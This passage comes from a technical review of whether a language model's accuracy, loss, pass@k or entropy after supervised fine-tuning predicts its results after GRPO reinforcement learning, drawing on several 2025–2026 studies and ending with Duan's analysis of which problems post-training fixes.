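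Kang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each way of preparing a model, tested several checkpoints from each run, and reported the best result. The best of four runs is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, so the reported scores are somewhat higher than a typical run would produce, especially for models whose runs vary a lot. A team that can do only one five-day run per checkpoint should expect noisier final scores, and so a weaker correlation, than the table shows.

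### What the held-out loss measures

The held-out loss is the model's average next-token error on solutions in the supervised dataset that were kept out of training. As Kang and colleagues repeated the same training examples more times, accuracy kept rising, but the held-out loss also rose, slowly at first and then steeply, which indicates that the model was overfitting those examples. Checkpoints with a higher held-out loss tended to gain less from reinforcement learning. If two checkpoints have the same accuracy, the one with the lower loss is the better choice, and a team can immediately discard any checkpoint that has both lower accuracy and higher loss than another.

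The loss can't be compared fairly between checkpoints trained on different datasets, because it also depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose one model trains on short, simple solutions and another on long, difficult ones, and each is tested on held-out solutions of its own kind. The first may have the lower loss simply because its solutions are easier to predict. Testing both on short solutions would favour the first model, which was trained on that style. Kang and colleagues had no common test set that was fair to every dataset, so they left this measure out of the second experiment.

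### Where the highest score misled

The clearest exceptions came from repeating training examples. Mistral's accuracy after supervised fine-tuning improved for up to four passes over the same data, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. In a set of Llama comparisons on the benchmark MATH-500, before reinforcement learning, models trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5% lower than models trained on repeated ones, but they scored 5.94% higher after it. In most of the experiments, though, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them both before and after reinforcement learning, so the earlier score correctly predicted which option would do better.

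Training on the shortest solutions also raised the intermediate score quickly and led to significantly lower final scores than training on a random sample. These solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily. One takes about 750 tokens to work out that if the chance of snow on 1 January is 1/20, the chance of snow on the next 1 January is also 1/20. Mistral got worse when trained on a small number of such examples, then recovered as the number grew. Its score after supervised fine-tuning returned to the original model's level with fewer examples than its score after reinforcement learning did, so for some amounts of data the intermediate score had recovered while the final score was still worse.

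On Qwen3-4B, the third model, the score before reinforcement learning was almost useless for predicting the score after it. Training on more supervised examples raised the earlier score substantially but didn't change the final one. With repeated passes over the same data, the final score fell below that of the base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only two of the datasets visibly improved the final score, one containing the longest solutions and one combining 10,000 of the longest with 10,000 of the shortest.

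Kang and colleagues treated Qwen3 as a qualitative example and left it out of the correlations, so their table covers only the two models whose results were clearly affected by supervised fine-tuning. A developer doesn't know in advance whether a new model will behave like Mistral or like Qwen3. The study also covers only mathematics and GRPO, with training examples and answers of at most about 8,000 tokens.

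Experiments on other tasks have found similar exceptions. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), a study of agents that navigate screens, compared reinforcement learning runs that started from checkpoints with one to five passes of supervised fine-tuning. The checkpoint with one pass began with lower rewards but learned faster and ended with the highest reward.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) found that, in programming, checkpoints with higher scores before reinforcement learning tended to reach lower peak scores during it. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 problems for between 1 and 5.8 passes, then trained every checkpoint for 400 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds. As the number of fine-tuning passes increased, pass@1 before reinforcement learning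 rose from 15.1% to 18.7%, while peak pass@10 during it fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.75.

How much the extra passes lower the score after reinforcement learning is less certain than whether they lower it. When Aphale and Liu tested the models again after training, with 128 samples per problem instead of 20, the least-trained checkpoint led the most-trained one by only 4.4 points in pass@10 (59.7% against 55.3%). The test had just 40 problems, and both models' scores had also fallen during reinforcement learning.

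The same procedure produced no reversal on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which started with a pass@1 of 35% to 41%. Its four checkpoints kept the same order in pass@10 and finished within about four points of each other. Aphale and Liu report a rank correlation of +1.00, but this compares pass@10 before and after reinforcement learning, whereas the −0.75 compares initial pass@1 with final pass@10. From their figures, the correlation between DeepSeek's initial pass@1 and final pass@10 is only about 0.3, which means very little with four checkpoints so close together.

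In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also saw stronger supervised checkpoints finish significantly below weaker ones after identical reinforcement learning, but they explain it differently. Example solutions may contain correct steps that the model would be unlikely to take by itself, and supervised fine-tuning gives those steps as much weight as any others. During reinforcement learning the model works from its own attempts, so, they argue, much of what it learned by imitation may not help it there.

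### When to stop supervised fine-tuning

*Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the diversity of a model's output, rather than its accuracy, to decide when to stop supervised fine-tuning. The study measured diversity by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and by self-BLEU, which is low when its sampled answers share little wording. On mathematics benchmarks, the supervised checkpoints with the most diverse output consistently gave better results after reinforcement learning than those with the highest accuracy.

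Li, Huzhang and colleagues attribute this to the model drifting too far from the base model's distribution, even before the usual signs of overfitting appear. If so, waiting for the held-out loss to rise would mean stopping too late. They also designed a supervised loss that adapts during training to protect the base model's distribution while the model learns new patterns. This loss improved the final results further.

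*SignalReasoner* (2026), a project on the mathematics of wireless signals, found that even a small rise in held-out loss during supervised fine-tuning can be followed by lower accuracy after reinforcement learning. The loss of its 3-billion-parameter model fell from 1.01 to 0.684, then rose to about 0.71. Reinforcement learning from the last checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than from an earlier one, so the developers used the earlier one in all later experiments. They suspect that the last checkpoint had overfit to the format and answer patterns of its training examples.

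Diversity cannot be the only criterion, though, because varied answers are useless if they are all wrong. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model Llama3.2-3B barely changed its score, from 2.3 to 2.2. After extensive supervised fine-tuning, the same model reached 70.1.

### Starting score and remaining room

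Ding and colleagues advise developers to continue supervised fine-tuning until the held-out loss has levelled off. That is closer to the usual practice of handing over the strongest supervised model. Their analysis splits the final result into the score after supervised fine-tuning and the room left for reinforcement learning to improve it. To estimate the room, they fitted a curve to the scores during each reinforcement learning run:

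score(x) = S + (A − S) / (1 + (x/C)^(−B))

Here x is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, S is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as x grows. The room for improvement is A − S, C is the computation needed to gain half of it, and B controls how steep the curve is. For example, one checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B started at 76.3 and had a fitted ceiling of 85.7, which leaves 9.4 points of room. With C at 13 and B at 1.5, the curve reaches 81.0 after 13 units of computation and 84.7 after 52.

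The split helps explain a result but cannot forecast one, because the room is known only after the reinforcement learning run. It does let us check how well the starting score would have predicted the ceiling. Ding and colleagues list the starting score and the ceiling for 32 supervised checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on five mathematics datasets and tested on six benchmarks.

The rank correlation between starting score and ceiling is about 0.6 across all 32 checkpoints and about 0.7 among the 12 trained on the largest dataset. By this measure, these results support the usual assumption no better than those of Kang and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Kang and colleagues used the best scores they measured, whereas the ceilings are extrapolations.

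Starting scores were most misleading when comparing checkpoints trained on different datasets. Five checkpoints, one from each dataset, started at 73.7 or 73.8, but their ceilings ranged from 76.8 to 82.0. The checkpoint from the smallest dataset, which had about 1,000 examples, reached its starting score with about one seventy-fifth of the computation that the one from the largest dataset needed, but the gap between its starting score and its ceiling was less than half as large. Among checkpoints from the largest dataset, that gap was between 8.2 and 10.1 points for all but the first, so those with higher starting scores mostly had higher ceilings.

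Choosing the highest-scoring supervised checkpoint usually gave a ceiling close to the best available. For each dataset, the table compares that checkpoint's ceiling with the highest ceiling any checkpoint reached.

| Supervised dataset | Average room | Ceiling of the top scorer | Best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | 3.7 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 102,000 easy examples | 4.2 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
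| 102,000 examples of mixed difficulty | 3.7 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| 102,000 hard examples | 5.4 | 80.6 | 85.2 |
| 889,000 examples | 9.4 | 85.1 | 85.7 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score before reinforcement learning lost nothing in two datasets and 0.6 points in two others. The 4.6-point loss on the hard examples may be partly an artefact. The checkpoint with the ceiling of 85.2 had more than twice as much estimated room to improve as the checkpoints saved just before and after it. Its curve also took longer to reach the halfway point than any other in that dataset, so more of its ceiling may be extrapolated.

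The score was also a good guide for choosing a dataset, provided that the model had trained on each dataset long enough to reach its best score. The best supervised scores put the five datasets in the same order as their best ceilings, with an ordinary correlation of 0.96. Ding and colleagues instead recommend using the lowest held-out loss during supervised fine-tuning, which correlated −0.90 with the best ceiling. They measured every model's loss on the same 199 solutions, drawn from the same kind of source as most of the training data, and so avoided the problem that Kang and colleagues had met. These results, from only five datasets, give no sign that the loss predicts the ceiling better than the score does.

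On Llama3.2-3B, the five datasets again ranked in the same order before and after reinforcement learning. This is only weak evidence that a higher score before leads to a higher score after, because reinforcement learning added at most three points, which could hardly have changed the order of supervised scores that ranged from 24.0 to 67.1.

The earliest checkpoint from the largest dataset contradicts the advice to wait. It had the lowest starting score in its group, 70.1, but its ceiling was 84.8, within a point of the best. Ding and colleagues still describe starting reinforcement learning this early as consistently worse, and their example is the next checkpoint, whose ceiling was 81.1. If the estimate of 84.8 is right, a short supervised stage would have done nearly as well with about a thirtieth of the supervised computation.

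They do agree with Kang and colleagues that supervised training can go on too long. They consider overfitting mild when the held-out loss is 2% to 10% above its minimum, and acceptable at that level for small or easy datasets. The loss at the last checkpoint in *SignalReasoner* was about 4% above its minimum. When they trained on the easy examples for more than three times as long as in the table, the loss rose further and the ceiling fell rapidly. The 32 checkpoints do not include that longer run, so the correlations of 0.6 and 0.7 don't cover the kind of overtraining that made accuracy scores most misleading in Kang and colleagues' work.

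## What predicts the result of reinforcement learning better than accuracy, and why?

Pass@k with a k of 16 or more has usually predicted the result of reinforcement learning better than accuracy has, as pass@64 did in Kang and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because GRPO learns from a problem only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, and average accuracy doesn't show how many problems are like this. But pass@k has also failed to predict the result in comparisons of overtrained checkpoints and of models trained with different supervised losses.

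### When a group of answers carries a signal

GRPO gives each of the n answers in a group a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

advantage of answer i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. With one right answer in eight, the right answer has an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong one has −1/8. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average of 0, and if all eight are right, every reward equals the average of 1. Either way, every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the weights. (Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. This rescales the advantages in mixed groups but cannot create any when the rewards are all alike.)

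Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt. All n answers are right with probability p^n and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, so:

chance of a useful group = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

With groups of eight answers, the share of groups that GRPO can use is 8% when the model's chance of solving the problem, p, is 0.01, 57% when p is 0.10 and 99% when p is 0.50. The share falls back to 57% at p = 0.90, because the model gets few wrong answers to learn from. The problem's pass@n is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which exceeds this share by p^n. When the model fails more often than it succeeds, p^n is under 0.4% for groups of eight, so pass@n almost exactly equals the share.

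Two checkpoints can have the same accuracy of 30% but differ in how much GRPO can improve them. One always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the rest. Each of its groups is entirely right or entirely wrong, so GRPO gets no training signal and the checkpoint stays at 30%. The other solves each problem 30% of the time. With groups of eight, 94% of its groups contain both right and wrong answers, so training can improve it on any problem in the set. Pass@8 is 30% for the first checkpoint and 94% for the second.

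Real checkpoints fall between these extremes. A checkpoint that solves half of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the others also has an accuracy of 30%, but its pass@8 is 50% and about 49% of its groups are useful.

Aphale and Liu also calculate the average strength of the signal. In a group where a share s of the answers is right, the average squared advantage is s(1 − s). Over many groups, s has a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so the expected squared advantage is p(1 − p)(n − 1)/n. For groups of eight, that is 0.22 at p = 0.5, 0.079 at p = 0.1 and 0.009 at p = 0.01.

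These formulas describe the model's current state, but p changes during training. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) points out that what the model learns on easier problems may carry over to harder ones. A problem that gives no signal at first may therefore give one later.

### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a theoretical account of why the usual training loss can miss what later stages need. They define a model's coverage profile as:

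Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = probability that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

Here π̂ is the model, π is the distribution that produced its training data, and the probability is over prompts x and answers y drawn from π. The profile is therefore the share of those answers to which the model assigns at most 1/N of their probability under π. A lower value means better coverage.

In a hypothetical example, two problems are equally common, and each has one correct solution that the training data always gives. Model A is very good at one problem and very bad at the other, while model B is mediocre at both.

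| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem 1 | 90% | 8% |
| Chance of solving problem 2 | 1% | 8% |
| Average loss per solution | 2.36 | 2.53 |
| Pass@1 | 45.5% | 8% |
| Cov_20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pass@20 | 59% | 81% |

Model A has the lower loss and much higher accuracy, but it makes the solution to problem 2 a hundred times too unlikely, so 20 attempts will usually miss it. Model B makes both solutions 12.5 times too unlikely, so 20 attempts will usually find each one. The loss averages the logarithm of this factor over all answers, whereas coverage counts the answers for which the factor exceeds a given number of attempts.

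The first main result concerns Best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, its success rate is pass@N. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. In the version that Malladi and colleagues restate, if Cov_N is at most one half, drawing 2N × ln(1/ε) answers is enough to bring Best-of-N's success rate within Cov_N + ε of the data's success rate. For N = 20 and ε = 0.05, this takes about 120 answers.

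The second result is that ordinary next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, even when its loss would imply poor coverage. A simple bound says that Cov_N is at most D / ln(N/e), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data over whole answers. D generally grows with the length of the answer, so judging by this bound alone, long solutions would need an astronomical number of attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage does not depend on length in this way, and that it improves faster than the loss as data increases, especially for large N.

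A model's divergence can be infinite even when it misses very few of the data's answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand in the data is "yes" and the rest are "no". A sample of 500 training examples will probably contain no "yes", and a model that learns from it will then give "yes" a probability of zero. This makes its divergence infinite, although it has missed only 0.1% of the data's answers.

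The theory assumes that some model in the class under study can represent the data distribution exactly, and that the data contains good answers to the task with reasonable probability. Its result on next-token prediction is about the model that fits the data best, and the paper analyses gradient descent only for a simpler class of models. Coverage usually cannot be measured, because π(y|x) is unknown unless the data came from a teacher model whose probabilities are available. Evaluators therefore use pass@k as a proxy.

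The proofs are about Best-of-N, and Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the need for coverage in methods like GRPO is less well understood. In their experiment on finding paths through graphs, the divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. At large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the divergence did.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model's reach?

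If reinforcement learning only made a model's existing good answers more frequent, the model's pass@k before training, at a large k, would set a ceiling on its final accuracy. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for this view by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

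In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell. Training moved many problems from a low success rate to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number that the model never solved. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model solved.

A model that attempts a mathematics problem many times can get the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on grade-school problems that each solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 out of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

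Even if the ceiling is real, it is a weak predictor of a model's final accuracy. Yue and colleagues tested six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all of them left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Supervised training between the measurement and reinforcement learning also changes the ceiling. A model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k they tested.

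One reply is that the training was too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training concentrates on answers that already work, which can narrow the range of problems a model can solve, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen that range. Yue and colleagues had left open whether a model given much more reinforcement learning would overtake the base model.

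A second reply is that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning causes the drop in pass@k at large k. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO to its checkpoints. On grade-school mathematics, GRPO after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, whereas GRPO applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both. Supervised fine-tuning can't explain all of Yue's results, because the mathematics models in that study also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues tested only a small model and at most 32 attempts, so both studies' results may hold for the ranges they tested.

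The studies disagree less about forecasting than this suggests. Bansal and colleagues found that base checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally had a higher pass@k after GRPO, even though training widened the range of problems they could solve. Their earliest checkpoints were less predictable. Some runs from the same checkpoint improved and others didn't, and the reported results include only the runs that improved.

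*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. Qu tested this on puzzles that require two operations on strings of digits, starting GRPO from checkpoints with very different amounts of prior success.

Before training 18 checkpoints with GRPO, six from each of three small models, Qu measured their pass@64 on 150 held-out puzzles. Nine checkpoints had a pass@64 of zero, and eight of those still solved nothing after training. The other nine all improved, including one that rose from 0.1% to 23% accuracy.

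The exception started at zero and reached an average accuracy of 48%. Qu found that this checkpoint had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training puzzles, so GRPO had some correct solutions to reinforce. A test set can therefore miss ability that shows up on the training problems. Among the nine checkpoints that started above zero, pass@1 ranked the final accuracies almost as well as pass@64 (correlations of 0.97 and 0.98). Their initial accuracies ranged from 0.1% to 96%, and almost any measure of ability gives the right order over such a wide range.

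### Raising coverage on purpose

Pass@k and the final score could correlate because better models score higher on both. To go beyond correlation, Malladi and colleagues changed supervised fine-tuning to raise coverage and then ran GRPO. Their method, TailSFT, first records the initial model's loss on every training example. At each step, it drops the examples in the batch whose loss has fallen the most since then and trains on the rest. This shifts training away from examples the model has already learned and toward those to which it still assigns low probability.

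The comparison with the initial model has a theoretical basis. Suppose the ideal result is the initial model with all wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. Malladi and colleagues prove that a rule based on this comparison, with the right setting, gives coverage at least as good as ordinary fine-tuning or any rule that stops at a fixed probability. A fixed-probability rule pushes every answer towards the same probability, and so discards the initial model's information about which right answers were more natural.

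They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on four datasets and tested it on several benchmarks. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark, by up to 17 points, but its effect on pass@1 was mixed. They then ran GRPO from one pair of checkpoints for each dataset and tested the mathematics pair on two benchmarks. In each cell below, the first figure is for ordinary fine-tuning and the second is for TailSFT.

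| Supervised data | Benchmark | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@16 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | MBPP+ (programming) | 53.0 / 51.4 | 74.7 / 78.8 | 69.6 / 73.5 |
| Magicoder | MBPP+ | 55.4 / 54.6 | 75.3 / 78.7 | 70.5 / 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | MBPP+ | 58.3 / 55.8 | 81.2 / 82.4 | 74.7 / 76.3 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | MATH-500, hardest level | 24.8 / 25.2 | 66.4 / 69.2 | 57.7 / 60.3 |
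| OpenMathInstruct-2 | AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 / 4.0 | 15.2 / 18.3 | 14.4 / 15.6 |

TailSFT led to higher accuracy after GRPO in all five comparisons. In the three programming comparisons, it had lower accuracy before GRPO, so a team choosing by pass@1 would have picked the worse checkpoint each time. Pass@16 ranks the six programming checkpoints in the same order as their final accuracy, while pass@1 has a rank correlation of only 0.54 with that order.

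This is the best evidence that raising coverage improves the result, although TailSFT may also change other properties of the model. For instance, dropping examples the model has already learned probably keeps it closer to its initial state, which could help GRPO regardless of coverage.

Malladi and colleagues also propose a way to tell in advance when ordinary fine-tuning is damaging coverage. They take the problems that the base model solves sometimes but not nearly always, and convert its pass@1 on each problem, p, to an expected pass@16 with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^16. They repeat this for the fine-tuned model on the same problems, then divide the sum of the decreases in expected pass@16 by the sum of the increases. A ratio above 1 means the model lost more coverage than it gained from fine-tuning.

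Suppose fine-tuning lowers the success rate on one problem from 10% to 2% and raises it on another from 30% to 60%. Average accuracy rises from 20% to 31%, but expected pass@16 falls from 81% to 28% on the first problem and can hardly rise on the second, where it was already 99.7%. In the experiments, 11 combinations had a ratio above 1. On the problems used to calculate the ratio, TailSFT improved coverage for ten of these combinations and left it about the same for the other. Several combinations with a ratio below 1 also improved, so a low ratio does not rule out a benefit.

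### Entropy in overtrained checkpoints

Pass@k also predicted poorly in Aphale and Liu's series of Qwen checkpoints, where accuracy had a correlation of −0.75 with peak pass@10 during GRPO. Before GRPO, pass@64 was between 90% and 93% for all five checkpoints, too close to the maximum to separate them. Pass@10 was 66% after one pass of supervised fine-tuning and 70% after 5.8 passes, but the checkpoint with 5.8 passes did worst during GRPO. Across the five averages, pass@10 before GRPO had a rank correlation of −0.6 with its peak during GRPO.

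Checkpoints with higher entropy tended to reach a higher peak pass@10. Aphale and Liu measured entropy at the point where the model is about to begin its answer, which requires no sampling. It fell from 0.227 after one pass to 0.120 after 5.8 passes, and its correlation with peak pass@10 was +0.69 over 15 runs (five checkpoints with three random seeds each). Accuracy had a slightly stronger correlation, but it was negative, so a developer who expected higher accuracy to lead to better results would have chosen the wrong checkpoint.

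Their explanation starts from the useful-group formula. They define a threshold p* as the success rate at which half of all groups have identical rewards:

(1 − p*)^n + (p*)^n = 1/2

For groups of eight, the second term is negligible, so p* is about 1 − 2^(−1/8), or 0.083. The threshold is 0.159 for groups of four and 0.042 for groups of sixteen, so doubling the group size only about halves it. According to Aphale and Liu, a model with low entropy gives nearly identical answers, its accuracy drops below the threshold during GRPO, and it then receives too little signal to recover. In one run, the accuracy of the most-trained Qwen checkpoint was down to 8.5% at step 50 and 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, according to the formula, 85% of groups provide no signal.

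The DeepSeek series, which showed no reversal, started at more than four times the threshold. All five Qwen checkpoints also started above it, at 1.8 to 2.3 times its value, and the one that did worst started highest. So the threshold did not predict which runs would get stuck, although Aphale and Liu conclude in their conference abstract that it sorts the two series correctly before any reinforcement learning. It does help explain why a run stays stuck, but a missing signal does not explain why accuracy fell so far.

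The formula also requires each problem's own success rate, and using the average instead makes the signal look stronger than it is. The most-trained Qwen checkpoint had an average accuracy of 18.7%, which by the formula would make 19% of groups of eight all wrong. But its pass@10 was 70%, so at least 30% of such groups would have been all wrong on the test problems.

Entropy worked less well as a practical screen than its correlation suggests. Aphale and Liu chose a cut-off of 0.18 from the Qwen results themselves. In the run they used for calibration, the screen flagged the checkpoint with 1.9 passes as risky, but that checkpoint was the best when they retested the models after GRPO. It missed the checkpoint with 3.8 passes, which was second worst. In their slides, Aphale and Liu credit the screen with a nine-point improvement from choosing the 1.9-pass checkpoint, even though it had flagged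 that checkpoint. On DeepSeek, the checkpoint with the highest entropy finished slightly behind the others.

Artificially raising entropy made the result of reinforcement learning worse. Aphale and Liu retrained the most-trained Qwen checkpoint with label smoothing, which teaches a model to spread a little probability over its whole vocabulary. Its accuracy before GRPO rose to 60%, the highest in the study, but its peak pass@10 during GRPO was only 21%, the lowest. Entropy can rise because a model gives more probability to useless tokens, which doesn't make right answers easier to find.

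### When pass@k puts training methods in the wrong order

Zhang and colleagues found that pass@k can also fail when checkpoints come from different supervised training methods. They fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with the standard loss and a range of alternatives. Some alternatives penalised drift from the base model, and others gave more weight to tokens that were already likely or unlikely under the model. They then ran identical GRPO on every checkpoint.

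On Qwen3-1.7B, a loss that ignored unlikely tokens gave the best accuracy before GRPO and the worst after it. Neither pass@k at large k nor majority-vote accuracy (the share of problems on which a model's most common answer is right) always matched the methods' ranking after GRPO. Kang and colleagues had varied the data and the amount of training but not the loss, which may be why pass@k worked better for them. Pass@k can still work when the loss changes, since pass@16 correctly ranked TailSFT against ordinary fine-tuning.

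Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the model that wrote the supervised examples (the writer) and the model trained on them (the student). Suppose an example solution goes through steps A, B and C. After A, the writer continues with B 90% of the time and then with C 80% of the time, so A is a good step for the writer. The student may give B a probability of only 20% and then C a probability of 10%, but supervised fine-tuning still teaches it to take step A. During reinforcement learning, the student has to continue from A by itself, and it will seldom take the steps that made A worthwhile.

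Their remedy, PEAR, multiplies the loss on each token by a weight that depends on the rest of the example:

weight of token t = γ^(T − t) × product over later tokens of (student's probability / writer's probability)

T is the length of the example, and γ is a discount just below 1. In the example, the weight of step A is about (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.03, so the student hardly learns it. In practice, Zhang and colleagues limit how much any one token can change the weight, so only a long run of unlikely tokens reduces it this far.

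Replacing ordinary fine-tuning with PEAR raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks after GRPO by 4 to 6 points on three models and from 14% to 39% on a fourth. The fourth had learned from a model of a different family, so its mismatch with the writer of the fine-tuning data was probably larger. The weight on each token needs to reflect the whole continuation. When Zhang and colleagues weighted each token only by its own probability ratio, three of four Qwen3 models did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

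PEAR checkpoints did not always score higher than ordinary ones before GRPO, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could miss their advantage. Distance from the base model would not have revealed it either, since PEAR moved the model's output about as far as the other methods did. PEAR did differ in the direction of its weight updates. Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps of supervised training and ten steps of GRPO from the same checkpoints, and found that the two kinds of update were more closely aligned for PEAR than for the alternatives. Unlike pass@k, this test requires running a short stretch of the reinforcement learning whose result it is meant to predict.

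## Can we tell which problems further training will fix?

An overall score does not show which problems a model will learn to solve. Developers need to know this when choosing training problems, as do evaluators worried about a particular ability. We can partly predict it for small models on mathematics. Different training runs from the same base model tend to improve performance on the same problems, but tests done before training explain less than a third of the predictable differences in gain. Results from a model already trained from the same base predict the gains better.

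### Eighteen runs from two base models

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, studied two base models with 1.5 billion parameters each. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill) had already learned from long worked reasoning, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a pretrained mathematics model. Duan collected eight post-training runs from the first and ten from the second. Sixteen were public checkpoints that various groups had trained with different data and algorithms. Duan trained the other two by distilling one of the public checkpoints.

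The test pool held up to 1,532 competition problems, after Duan removed those found in several public training sets. Each base model attempted most problems 256 times, and each trained model attempted them 64 times. The analysis concentrates on problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. This left 156 problems for R1-Distill and 249 for Qwen2.5-Math. (For the latter, Duan also set aside problems on which the base model often failed to give a final answer, because learning to finish an answer would have looked like learning mathematics.)

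Many attempts per problem are needed to identify reliably which problems are hard for a model. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, labelled a problem hard if a model's measured success rate was at most 10%, then checked whether a repeat evaluation gave the same labels. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, the two sets of hard problems overlapped by only 63% to 73%. They estimate that an overlap of 90% would take 242 attempts.

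### How the noise ceiling works

A signal may predict gains poorly because it is a bad signal, or because the gains depend on chance events during training that no signal could predict. Duan distinguishes these cases with a noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the runs' average gain that any advance signal could be expected to reach.

Duan treats eight Qwen2.5-Math runs as independent, one from each family of related checkpoints. The split-half agreement, r, measures how far two halves of this set agree on which problems gain more. The runs are split into two groups of four, and the gain on each problem is averaged within each group. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages is then averaged over every possible split to give r.

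An average over all eight runs is steadier than an average over four. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates its reliability:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

R is the share of the variance in average gains that comes from lasting differences between problems rather than chance variation in these eight runs. A signal that captured those differences perfectly would have a correlation of √R with the average gains, by the rule for noisy scores given earlier. This correlation is the noise ceiling. A signal whose correlation with the average gains is ρ explains a fraction ρ²/R of the variance that a perfect signal would explain.

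The ceiling for these eight runs was 0.90, so R is 0.81 and r must have been about 0.68. A signal that had a correlation of 0.45 with the average gains would explain 0.45²/0.81, or 25%, of the explainable variance.

The method assumes that each run's gains are a shared part plus an independent deviation, so it would count an error common to all runs as agreement. The base model's estimated success rate could introduce such an error, because the same estimate is subtracted in every gain. If that estimate is too low on a problem by chance, all the runs appear to improve on it. When Duan used separate base samples for the two halves, the ceiling fell from 0.90 to 0.84 on Qwen2.5-Math and from 0.89 to 0.80 on R1-Distill, so most of the agreement is real.

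### Shared within a base model, not between them

The agreement also held on problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions, where the ceiling was 0.89 for both base models. But these ceilings apply to an average over several runs, and a single run is much less predictable. Consistent differences between problems across runs accounted for only 28% of the variance in a single run's gains on R1-Distill and 36% on Qwen2.5-Math. Sampling noise accounted for 5% and 7%, and the rest was specific to the run.

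Gains are therefore harder to predict for a developer about to do only one run. The gains of two runs from different families had a median correlation of 0.50 on R1-Distill and 0.33 on Qwen2.5-Math. Under the same assumptions, even a perfect advance signal would correlate with a single run's gains at only about 0.71 (√0.50) on R1-Distill and 0.57 (√0.33) on Qwen2.5-Math. Consistent with this, Duan also found that the average gains of seven R1-Distill runs predicted those of the eighth with a correlation of 0.67.

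The pattern largely disappeared between base models. On 152 problems that both base models solved sometimes but no more than half the time, the two models' average gains had a correlation of only 0.25 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.42). The ceilings on these problems were 0.90 and 0.91, so noise cannot explain the low correlation. Duan concludes that which problems training will fix depends on how the base model relates to a problem and hardly at all on the problem itself. Consistent with this, labels for features such as topic, number of steps and the need for a key insight explained just 2% of the explainable variance on R1-Distill.

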